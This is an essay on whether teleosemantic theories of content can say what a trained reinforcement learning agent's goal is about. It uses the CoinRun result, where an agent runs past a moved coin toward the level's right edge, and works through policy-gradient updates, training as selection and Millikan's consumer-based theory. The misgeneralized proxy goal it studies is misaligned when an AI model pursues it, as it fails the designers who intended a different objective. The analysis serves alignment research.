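# What a trained agent's goal is about: consumer-based and informational teleosemantics compared

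## The question, and a game-playing agent that raises it

Teleosemantics is a family of theories about mental content, or what makes an inner state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, stand for one thing and not another. According to these theories, what a state represents depends on its function or the functions of the mechanisms around it. A function here is the effect that led natural selection or learning to keep the state or mechanism. Philosophers first developed these theories in the 1980s with animals and people in mind.

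In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to reward. This process also keeps some things and discards others because of their effects. If teleosemantics applies to the products of such training, we should be able to use it to work out what a trained agent's goal is about. An experiment with a simple video game shows why we need a theory to answer this question.

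### The agent that ran past the coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

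Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy network on this game. A policy network is a neural network that takes in observations, here the pixels of the screen, and outputs a probability for each possible action. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The training algorithm used these rewards to adjust the network's weights over 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

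Then the researchers put the coin in random, reachable places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the recordings in *coinrun videos*, the character reaches the end, the clock runs out and the reward is zero. The 2022 conference version of the paper calls this "goal misgeneralization", a term taken from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). In an ordinary failure to generalize, by contrast, an agent gets stuck or flails.

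Langosco and colleagues plotted how often the agent missed the coin as a curve, but did not print the rates in the text. Their main finding was that misgeneralization fell steeply once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and fell further with more. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented an early version of the curve, and a commenter called adamShimi estimated from the graph a drop to a third at the 2% mark.

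Exact figures come from a replication. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the same number of levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That looks respectable until one compares it with a baseline that merely alternates at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. Most of the agent's coins, in other words, were coins that happened to lie in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think that the remaining 3.63 points may reflect nothing more than skill at staying alive, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. (Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked for the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary method. That method reached 71.70%,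 after a person had picked the right one of two candidate reward functions.)

The coin may have had some influence, though. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it could not see the coin. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than that. Their baseline differs from Armstrong's, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

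Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for instead of the coin. Its ordinary runs fit "go to the end wall" and "go right" equally well. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "go right". But the system also had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and which the training algorithm uses to judge actions. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just short of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the system had more than one substitute for the coin, with the agent's movements fitting "go right" and the critic's estimate linked to the wall.

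### What later work has added

Later research has done more to explain the result than to revise it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within only the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to fetch it from anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized the phenomenon in a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale the total reward in a level to lie between 0 and 1, and call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect at the substitute goal falls more than an amount C short of the best possible score on the true goal. Suppose that a share α of training levels and a share β of levels after deployment are distinguishing, and that training finds some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training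 could deliver a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. This is because pursuing the substitute in training loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.

In the original CoinRun experiment α was zero, so the condition holds even for flawless training, because the reward did not favour an agent that goes for coins over one that goes right. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 on average, and less in practice, since it reaches some coins anyway. This small penalty changed the behaviour a lot, which suggests that real training can have a very tight tolerance. The theorem establishes only a possibility and does not predict which policy a given network will learn.

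Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a different training objective closes the gap. It minimises a policy's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best achievable score, on the mix of levels where that regret is largest. If an agent ran past coins, an adversary choosing the levels would keep moving the coin. The proof assumes that such levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. In grid-world experiments, methods of this kind resisted misgeneralization better than standard training, though not in every case.

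Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first, p_agt(τ), is its probability under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward function. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average and reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that they never formally define "low". Langosco and colleagues concede that the probabilities quickly become intractable in complex environments. They computed them for a small grid world, but the verdict on CoinRun is based on watching the agent play.

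The definition is also limited to behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their version does not require the model to contain any representation of a goal. They count behaviour as "consistent with" a goal if one can view it as solving some task well. Teleosemantics addresses the separate question of whether something inside the network represents the coin, the wall or the rightward direction.

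### Five candidates

If the CoinRun agent has a goal, there are at least five things it could be about.

| Candidate | What it is | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | what the designers wanted the agent to achieve | getting the coin, wherever it lies |
| Rewarded condition | the state of affairs on which reward in fact depended during training | the character's touching the coin |
| Proxy | a feature of the environment that went along with the rewarded condition in training but did not itself cause the reward | the right-hand end of the level |
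| Proximal feature | something at or near the input, through which the agent detects things further away | a patch of yellow pixels, or the edge that the wall makes on the screen |
| Reward signal | the number that the training algorithm receives | the 10 |

The intended goal and the rewarded condition are the same here, so a badly written reward function can't explain the outcome. The two can differ. If a programming error had attached the reward to the wall instead of the coin, the rewarded condition would have been touching the wall, but the intended goal would not have changed.

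The coin and the wall are distal features, meaning objects in the environment at the far end of the causal chain that leads to the input. The environment is simulated, but the game tracks the coin's position separately from drawing it. The pixels are at the near end of the chain. The reward signal is at neither end, because it went to the training algorithm and the CoinRun network received only images. Some agents do observe their rewards. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and its input included its past reward. It had learned in training to follow an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, despite repeated penalties.

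All five candidates occurred together throughout training. Moving the coin was a decoupled test, which separates features that had always occurred together. Such a test shows what the agent does when the features are separated, but inferring from that behavior what the agent's inner state is about requires a theory of content.

### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

A *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that represents something, such as the pattern of activations in one layer of the network while a coin is on the screen. Its *content* is what it represents. The content of the thought that blossoms are forming is that blossoms are forming, whatever brain state carries the thought.

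A state that has content can *misrepresent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The person's inner state has the content *cat*, so it misrepresents the paper. A theory of content must allow for such mistakes, but the most obvious theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not. Since the paper caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents cats *or* crumpled paper, and so the person made no mistake.

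Content can also be *descriptive* or *directive*. Descriptive content is how a state presents the world as being, and directive content is what a state is there to bring about. The belief that today is sunny is descriptive, and it is false if it is raining. The desire for chocolate is directive, so if there is no chocolate it is unfulfilled rather than false. A goal is a directive state, but most of the standard examples in the literature on content are perceptions and beliefs, so applying their lessons to goals takes some care.

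The CoinRun agent's run past the coin to the wall is consistent with two explanations. The agent may have had the goal its designers intended, with a directive state about the coin, but a mistaken descriptive state that placed the coin at the right-hand end. Or its directive state may have been about the right-hand end all along and its descriptive states accurate, in which case it had a different goal and made no mistake.

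### Function as a product of history

Teleosemantics uses the biological notion of function as a standard that a state can fail to meet. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so its function cannot just be what it currently does. Most teleosemanticists take a function to be a *selected effect*, which is the effect of earlier instances of a thing that explains why evolution, or some similar process, kept or copied it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function.

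Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is too broad. Suppose a man grips a pole, current runs through him as a result, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, but nobody would call that its function. The analysis is also too narrow, because its first condition seems to rule out a function for any part that fails to perform it.

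Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan dropped that clause and replaced Wright's looser "because" with selection. Neander's 1991 definition, for physiology, says that an item's function is what items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. A pineal gland therefore has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease has left it unable to. Millikan's account is broader because it doesn't require copying to go through genes, so a practice that people pass on by imitation can also acquire a function. Other philosophers have counted individual learning as a source of functions, and that extension matters most for a network with no biological ancestors.

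### The frog

Selected effects do not settle every question about content. The standard example is a frog. When something small and dark moves across the frog's field of view, a state of its visual system triggers a snap of the tongue. In the frog's habitat, such things are flies or other edible insects often enough to keep the frog fed. But the frog also snaps at a small lead pellet flicked past it.

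Philosophers have proposed that the frog's visual state represents *fly*, *frog food*, *small, dark, moving thing* or, nearest to the input, *a certain pattern of light on the retina*. If the content is *fly* or *food*, the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, but if it is *small, dark, moving thing*, the state is accurate and the frog is just unlucky. *Fly* and *food* give different results for an edible beetle, which is food but not a fly. The evolutionary record does not obviously favour any of these contents, because the frog's ancestors got food by catching flies, which they did by responding to small, dark, moving things through patterns of light on the retina.

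The pellet tests the frog in the same way that the moved coin tests the CoinRun agent, by separating features that used to occur together. The parallel is not exact. A fly is itself small, dark and moving, so two of the rival contents pick out the same object by different properties, whereas the coin and the wall are separate objects that happened to be side by side.

### Two ways to choose

According to consumer-based teleosemantics, which Millikan founded, a state's content depends on the mechanisms that use the state. The content is the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to do their job in the way that explains their past success. In Millikan's 1989 account, how the state came about does not affect what it represents.

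Fred Dretske began informational teleosemantics, and Neander developed her own version. Both base a state's content on the mechanism that produces the state. For Dretske, the content is what selection shaped that mechanism to indicate, and for Neander it is what selection shaped the mechanism to respond to. A condition that benefited the user of the state can therefore be its content only if the mechanism was also sensitive to that condition.

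## Producers, consumers and selection inside a policy network

To assign content to a state, both branches of teleosemantics require a history of selection, a mechanism that produces the state, the state itself (the vehicle), and a mechanism that uses it. All four are easy to identify in the frog. Evolution supplied the history. The retina and the nerve cells behind it produce the vehicle, a burst of firing, and the machinery that aims the tongue uses it.

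A policy network has plausible counterparts to the producer, vehicle and consumer. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the units' activations change with every new image. The early layers, which turn pixels into something more abstract, would be the producer. A pattern of activations would be the vehicle, and the later layers, which end in the action probabilities, would be the consumer. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look for a language model's representations in its temporary activations rather than its weights.

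Training would supply the history. The other three parts depend on that history, because a layer counts as a producer or consumer in the relevant sense only if it has a function, and a network has no ancestors to inherit one from.

### What the training rule strengthens

Many reinforcement learning methods build on the *policy-gradient rule*. The agent acts, reward follows or does not, and every weight θ then changes by

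Δθ = α · G · ∂ log π(u | o) / ∂θ

Here π(u | o) is the probability the network gave to the action u it took after observing o. G is the total reward that followed, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative measures how much a slight increase in θ would have raised the log-probability of that action.

A weight goes up if raising it would have made a well-rewarded action more likely, and down if lowering it would have done so. The change is larger when the weight had more effect on the action's probability and when more reward followed. The update formula has no term for what caused the reward. If a network headed right because of a wall and was rewarded for reaching a coin that happened to be there, the update reinforces the connections that carried the wall signal.

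A network with only two adjustable weights shows the effect. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and makes a single move, left or right. Let w be +1 if there is a wall on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let c give the side of the coin in the same way. The network computes a score, or *logit*,

z = 3·a·w + b·c

and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a positive score favours right. Training can change a and b. The 3 is fixed, and it makes the wall stand out more in the input than the coin does, as a large object on a screen might. A move toward the coin earns 1, and a move away from it earns nothing.

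In training, the wall and the coin are always on the same side, so w = c. Both weights start at zero, so the agent's first move is equally likely to go either way. If it moves toward the coin, the rule raises a by 1.5α and b by 0.5α; otherwise G is zero and neither weight changes. Later updates shrink as the agent becomes more reliable, but by the same factor for both weights, so a and b keep growing in the ratio 3 to 1. The wall never caused any reward. Its weight, a, grows faster only because a change in a affects the score three times as much as the same change in b.

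By the time a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, the score in the coin's direction is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, and the agent goes to the coin 98.2% of the time. If the coin is moved to the side opposite the wall, the wall contributes 3.6 in one direction and the coin 0.4 in the other. The net score is 3.2 in favour of the wall, so the agent goes to the wall 96.1% of the time, which could not be seen from its nearly perfect training record.

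Suppose instead that the designers separate the two in a share p of training episodes. In those episodes a rewarded move goes away from the wall, so it lowers a by 1.5α while still raising b by 0.5α. Half of all first moves earn a reward, so the average first change to a is

½ · [(1 − p) · 1.5α − p · 1.5α] = 0.75α · (1 − 2p)

compared with 0.75α when the two always go together. The first gradient on the wall weight is therefore smaller by the factor 1 − 2p, and the average first change to b stays at 0.25α whatever p is. At p = ½ the wall is no guide to the coin, and the pressure on a disappears.

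At p = 0.02 the factor is 0.96, but separating the coin from the wall in that share of episodes made a large difference in CoinRun. In the two-weight network most of the correction comes later. As the agent becomes reliable in ordinary episodes, they contribute less to the gradient, and the separated episodes make up a growing share of it. When 3a is well above b, the pressure on a reverses once b exceeds ½ ln((1 − p)/p), or about 1.95 for p = 0.02. Even then the correction is slow in this model, because an agent that almost always goes to the wall seldom reaches a misplaced coin. Real networks have many more ways to detect the coin, so the model explains why a proxy can win but can't be used to estimate how much separation would prevent it.

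### Whether training confers functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows selected effects to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". Whether training is similar enough is disputed.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can give features functions, as natural selection does, because in both processes features persist because of their effects. Each process involves a system with features that can persist or change. The system receives inputs from an environment, its outputs affect that environment, and feedback determines which features stay. In CoinRun, the features are the weights, or the dispositions they produce, and the feedback is reward. On this view, a feature's function is whatever effect caused it to stabilise.

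Persisting because of its effects is not enough to give something a function, since the man's grip on the electrified pole would then have one. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, deals with such cases by listing the processes that can give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He also requires that the system produce the outcome robustly, from different starting points and in varied conditions. The CoinRun agent, which reached coins across 100,000 different training levels, seems to qualify. Shea applies the account to an artificial network called ALCOVE, a small model that sorts objects into two boxes. Training replaced configurations of weights that sorted wrongly and stabilised those that sorted correctly, so putting an object of category A into box A became one of ALCOVE's functions.

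Shea also allows deliberate design as a source of functions, but leaves it out of his explanation of where content first comes from, since a designer's intentions already have content. Design and training can give a network conflicting functions. If a programming error attached the reward to the wall, the agent would have the function of fetching coins by design and of reaching the wall by training.

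In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau give the closest biological parallel to weight training. They describe a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse onto a third neuron that triggers feeding. Because the rat gets food only from red things, its brain keeps the red neuron's synapse and eliminates the blue neuron's. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving synapse, although it never reproduced, has the function of causing feeding because it persisted when a rival did not.

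They also point to research on dopamine, which certain neurons release in response to unexpected rewards. One plausible hypothesis is that dopamine acts as a global signal that strengthens only the synapses that took part in the rewarded behaviour. The policy-gradient rule works very similarly. It broadcasts one number, G, to every weight, and each weight changes in proportion to its influence on the action.

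One objection to all this is that gradient descent selects nothing. Gradient descent repeatedly changes weights in whatever direction most reduces an error, and the policy-gradient rule changes them in the same way to increase reward. Selection needs variants, some of which lose out. Here there is only one network, and the algorithm calculates which way to move its weights, much as someone tunes a guitar string by turning the peg rather than trying out different strings. A deeper problem is that a selected effect is something that earlier instances of a thing actually did, whereas the rule responds to what a slightly larger weight *would have* done. In the corridor, the weight a was zero at the first move and had no effect on it, yet the rule raised a.

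Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations in evolution are random, unlike the adjustments made in training. They consider this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics because both processes optimise something, which gives a basis for distinguishing normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. This argument is too quick, because a ball rolling into a valley also follows a gradient, and nobody thinks that it acquires a function by doing so. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, but notes the objection that the gradient biases the variation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead treats the variants as patterns inside the network. On this view, the random initial weights supply an abundance of patterns, and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones.

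*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows a further similarity between gradient descent and selection. It considers a single network, rather than a population, whose weights undergo small random mutations that are accepted or rejected according to their effect on the error. Averaged over many independent runs, the weights change just as they would under gradient descent. This suggests that if mutation and rejection confer functions, gradient descent does too. But functions depend on what actually happened, and gradient descent doesn't generate and reject mutations.

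*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) states explicitly that a function requires differential persistence or reproduction within a population whose members affect one another's chances. This is also why Garson and Papineau deny that rocks on a beach have functions. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Weights do affect each other. In the corridor, with the coin weight b at 0.4 and the wall weight a at zero, the average change to b would be 0.24α per episode. With a at 1.2 it is only 0.018α, because the agent already goes to the coin's side almost every time and there is little left to correct. The wall weight therefore reduces the average change to the coin weight by a factor of nearly 14. This is competition of a sort, although neither weight eliminates the other.

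This objection has less force against policy networks than against the language models that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, because trial and error shapes a policy network's behaviour. The agent in the corridor at first moved both ways, and only the moves toward the coin earned reward. These moves were variants with actual effects, and the training algorithm strengthened the disposition behind the successful ones. Garson and Papineau cite Millikan for the view that this kind of shaping is itself a selection process. A network that learns from labelled examples doesn't try anything out, since the algorithm is given the right answer and calculates the correction. The functions therefore belong most clearly to dispositions to act, and to weights only through those dispositions.

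Anyone who still denies that training is selection can fall back on Millikan's account of *derived* functions. A chameleon's skin colour can have the derived function of hiding it against a shade of yellow that no ancestor encountered, because evolution built a mechanism whose function is to match the skin to the background. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs functions of this kind and that they can cover learned traits. A training algorithm is an artefact for producing weights that earn reward, so the weights might derive functions from it. But Shea's discussion shows that a general-purpose learning mechanism has only a very general function, which isn't enough to tell whether a state it produces on hearing a loon is supposed to track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Training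 algorithms are at least as general, so anything specific to coins has to come from the feedback in the game.

### Functions for parts, goals for whole systems

Even if training gives a network functions, it does not follow that the network has a goal, since hearts have functions but no goals. Butlin uses the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning to separate systems that have goals from those that only have functions. In supervised learning, the algorithm compares each output with a correct answer. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and whose outputs do not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback does not include the right answer, and what the system does now affects what it encounters later.

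Butlin starts from Dretske's account of agency, in which an output is an action if learning has connected it to an inner state partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. AlexNet meets this condition, because a pattern that correlates with pandas comes to cause the output "panda" as a result of that correlation. But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything, so Butlin adds that the learning process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it uses information about how outputs lead to new inputs and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

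His main illustration is Q-learning, a method in which the system estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking action u in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate Q(s, u) in the direction of

R + γ·Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later reward, and Q(s′, u′) is its estimate for the best action in the state it has now reached. If a reward lies three steps away, the estimate for the last step rises first, then the one before it, and so on back. An action that earns nothing by itself can thus gain a high value because of where it leads.

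The policy-gradient rule is closer to Monte Carlo control, another method that Butlin accepts, which records how much total reward followed each action. Monte Carlo control doesn't record which states the actions led to, but those states still influence learning through the total. G plays the same role in the policy-gradient rule. A CoinRun agent that jumps over a pit near the start of a level gets no reward for the jump itself, but the algorithm strengthens the disposition to jump because the agent later reached the coin. The agent therefore has a goal by Butlin's definition.

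The agent in the corridor does not influence its later inputs, because the episode ends after one move. Butlin excludes *bandit* problems for the same reason. In these, a system learns which of several options gives the most reward. The wall weight can have a function even though the agent whose behaviour it controls has no goal in this sense.

Because an agent's goal depends on its history, the agent keeps that goal after its designers freeze the weights. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy the agent's actions would have no goal, even if observers could not tell the two apart by their behaviour. Butlin accepts this consequence. Anyone who thinks a goal should be discoverable from how a system works now will object to it, but it follows from a reliance on history that all selected-effects theories share.

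Butlin's goals are also not very specific. The standard of success is cumulative reward over episodes, which does not settle whether the goal concerns the coin, touching it or the number that the training algorithm receives. He expressly leaves representation out of his account of what makes something an agent. Using teleosemantics to choose among the three candidates requires finding a producer, a vehicle and a consumer.

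### Every layer produces and consumes

Dividing the network into early producer layers and later consumer layers was a convenience. Layer 5 consumes layer 4's output and produces layer 6's input, so a division at any other layer would be just as good. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so a single state feeds several later layers directly.

This threatens to make a consumer-based theory circular. A state's content depends on what its consumer needed to succeed. If the consumer of layer 4 is layer 5, then layer 5 succeeds by passing the right pattern to layer 6, and what makes that pattern right seems to depend on what the pattern itself represents. Shea, whose own theory of content does not rely on consumers, raises this worry about treating each layer as a consumer of the one below. He also cites Rosa Cao's argument that brains, with their feedback loops and cross-connections,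 offer no principled way of picking out consumers either.

One solution is to follow the chain of consumers to the agent's actions, since only actions have a standard of success that does not depend on further representations, namely whether reward follows. Garson and Papineau take this approach in replying to Cao, who holds that a single neuron's signal can be about little more than the chemistry of its neighbours. They assume that the ultimate consumer is the motor routine for feeding, whose success depends on food being present, not on a particular quantity of neurotransmitter. On this approach, the consumer of any state in a policy network would be everything between that state and the action.

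This avoids the circle but can fail to distinguish the contents of different units. Suppose a unit in layer 2 that responds to vertical edges and a unit in layer 8 that responds to coins have the same ultimate consumer, and the same condition explains that consumer's success. The theory may then imply that both units represent that there is a coin to the right. A consumer-based theorist needs a further reason to give them different contents, such as the different contribution each makes to the final action.

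Informational theories face the same lack of boundaries when they identify the producer. The producer of a state in layer 8 could be layer 8 alone, responding to layer 7, or the whole stack up to that point, responding to the screen or to the game. Each choice gives a different candidate for what training shaped the producer to respond to. Unlike consumer-based theories, though, informational theories can easily distinguish the edge unit from the coin unit, because the two units respond to different things.

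### One trunk, two heads

Many systems have a critic like the one in CoinRun. In *actor-critic* training, one stack of layers, the trunk, feeds both an action head, which gives the action probabilities, and the critic, or value head. The critic's estimate V(o) then goes into the training rule:

Δθ = α · (G − V(o)) · ∂ log π(u | o) / ∂θ

An action now gains strength only if it led to more reward than the critic's estimate, and it loses strength if it led to less. The algorithm also trains the value head to bring V(o) closer to the G that followed. This training resembles supervised learning, since the feedback supplies the number that the head should have produced. On Butlin's distinction, the value head by itself would have the function of estimating reward, while the goal would belong to the whole system that acts.

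Training updates the trunk with gradients from both heads, so the trunk's states have two histories of selection as well as two consumers. A pattern of activations that occurs when the character nears the end of a level therefore has two sets of success conditions. The action head succeeds if moving right leads to the coin, and the value head succeeds if its estimate matches the amount of reward still to come.

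Biology has similar cases. Shea mentions the flash of a firefly, which indicates a receptive female to other fireflies and a meal to predators. The signal that makes the worm *C. elegans* crawl forward is a closer match. When the worm feels pressure at its front end, a reflex pushes back to keep it balanced, which would interfere with crawling. So the signal that drives the muscles also goes to the reflex and cancels it. Shea reads this same signal as having directive content for the muscles (move forward) and descriptive content for the reflex (the worm is about to move forward).

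A state in the trunk could work like this, meaning "go right" for the action head and "reward is near" for the value head. But Shea also describes a contrasting case, in which people and animals seem to use a single register in the brain for the approximate number of things, whether dots, flashes or tones. He finds it more explanatory to say that the register represents number throughout, and that different processes use this content differently, than to say that it represents dots for one purpose and tones for another. Similarly, a state in the trunk might have the single descriptive content that the end of the level is close, which each head uses differently. The choice between these readings matters for goals, because on the second, any directive content arises only in the action head, not in the trunk.

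It also affects what we can learn from the critic. Removing the value head after training would not change any of the agent's moves. The link between the critic's estimate and the wall in CoinRun is therefore evidence about a consumer that influenced the agent's behaviour only through training. The action head could have used different features of the same trunk, which would fit the mismatch between the critic and the agent's movements.

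### A goal without a vehicle

An agent may have no internal state that represents its goal, and so no state to interpret. In the corridor network, the activations are the two inputs and the score, which together determine where the wall is, where the coin is and which way to move. None of them represents the wall *as the agent's goal*. The agent goes to walls because the weight a is large. This weight has the same value in every episode, whatever is on the screen, and no later part of the network receives it as a signal.

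A larger network could likewise contain states that represent walls, coins and pits, and connections that turn these into movements toward the right, without any state whose content is that the agent should reach the right-hand end. The goal would then be implicit in the weights. Butlin could still attribute a goal to the agent, since his account doesn't require an inner representation of one. But teleosemantics assigns contents to vehicles, and there would be no vehicle for this goal's content.

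The weights themselves might be the vehicle. In the case of the rat, Garson and Papineau identify the vehicle with the synapse's *being active*, which is a passing state like an activation. But in the case of a dog that learns to expect food after a bell, they allow that the new connection represents that food follows bells, and a connection is a standing structure much like a weight. One could extend this to a policy network and treat the strong connection from wall to movement as representing that the wall is to be reached. But it is hard to find a consumer for a weight, because later layers use activations and the weight is part of the machinery that uses them. It is also hard to say where one weight's content would end and the next one's begin in a network where every disposition depends on thousands of weights.

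On a stricter view, even activations might not count as representations. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls a network's hidden activations statistical encodings because they compress regularities in the training data. According to Wu, representation in the stricter sense requires that later processing be sensitive to what a state is about, and that errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer. Teleosemanticists would answer that functions supply the standard of error, but this answer depends on how well they can argue that training confers functions.

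An experiment Shea discusses shows when a system does need a separate state for what it is pursuing. Mante and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots. On some trials the monkeys earned juice for an eye movement that matched the more common colour, and on others for one that matched the main direction of motion. A symbol at the bottom of the screen indicated which rule applied. In Shea's simplified version of their model, one inner state registers whether colour or motion will bring the juice, and it determines which of the two drives the eye movement. This state could be wrong, and the monkey would then go by colour when it should have gone by motion.

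The monkeys needed such a state because what earned them juice changed from trial to trial. In CoinRun the coin was the only source of reward in every level, so the agent could do well without a state that registered what it was pursuing.

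## The consumer-based view: content is what the user of the state needed

According to Ruth Millikan's theory, the CoinRun agent could have a purpose even if it has no inner state that registers what it is pursuing. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) argues that the most basic purposes are never represented. An inner statement of an animal's purpose would guide the animal only if the animal used the statement in a certain way, and using it in that way would be a further purpose. If the animal had to represent that purpose too, the series would never end.

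Her example of an unrepresented purpose is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off after passing females. He does not fly straight at a female but turns so as to intercept her. Let φ be how many degrees the target's image lies off the centre of his retina, and ω how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. According to the biologists Collett and Land, he turns by

φ − ω/10 ± 180

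degrees. If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, he turns by 130°, since 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 and the minus sign only gives the direction. Millikan thinks it unlikely that the fly consults any inner version of this formula. Following it is still one of his purposes, because males that followed it caught females, and this helps to explain why the mechanism spread.

### Working back from the user

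Millikan set out how states get their contents in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989). She starts with whatever uses the state. In the male hoverfly, the machinery that turns and accelerates the body uses a signal from the eye. This machinery's function is to catch females, since only males that caught one passed it on.

The next step is to explain how the machinery did this when it succeeded. Millikan calls this a *Normal explanation* and the conditions it includes *Normal conditions*. The hoverfly's formula gives the right turn only for a target of a certain size and speed. Female hoverflies are all about the same size, so a male first sees one at roughly 0.7 metres. Females cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. A distant bird can cast a similar image, but chasing it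 doesn't get him a mate. We therefore can't explain the past successes without mentioning a female.

"Normal" is capitalized because Normal conditions can be rare. A condition counts as Normal because it explains the successes, however few there were. Male hoverflies, for example, chase pebbles, midges and birds, and only very occasionally a female. Similarly, the eyeblink reflex may close the eye many times unnecessarily for each time it keeps something out.

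The last step is to find the mapping between states and conditions that had to hold for the successes to occur. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the angle of the dance. They find nectar if a dance 10° off the vertical goes with nectar 10° off the line from the hive to the sun, a dance at 20° with nectar at 20°, and so on. The content of a dance is whatever this mapping pairs it with, so even a dance at an angle no bee has used before has content.

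In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga summarizes the theory in a definition. A state describes a condition if the *least detailed* Normal explanation of how the state's user performed its function has to mention that condition. The least detailed explanation of how the heart performs its function mentions a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. It leaves out where the impulses come from and that gravity stayed constant.

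By this method, the frog's visual state represents food. The state's user is the snapping and swallowing machinery, whose function is to feed the frog. The frog found food by detecting small, dark, moving things, but catching them served that function only when they were nourishing. The content *fly* would be too narrow, because an edible beetle would have fed the frog just as well. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, its visual state misrepresents the pellet as food.

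The argument against *fly* depends on the principle that an explanation should leave out whatever contributes nothing to it. In Millikan's example, a red, fur-lined coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, and its color is irrelevant. She uses the same principle against made-up rules that happen to fit the past. Suppose that no male hoverfly had ever met a female whose image moved at between 500° and 510° per second. The rule "follow the formula, except between 500° and 510°, when you should stay put" would fit every past success. But no male ever caught a female because of the exception, so obeying it is not one of the fly's purposes.

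### What a directive is for

These contents are all descriptive, whereas a goal is directive. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the two kinds of content separately. A descriptive state's content is a circumstance that had to hold for its user to succeed. A directive state's content is the effect that the state has the function of guiding its users to bring about, as a blueprint guides builders. We therefore find out what a directive state is about by asking what such states did in the past that explains why they, or the mechanism that produces them, persisted.

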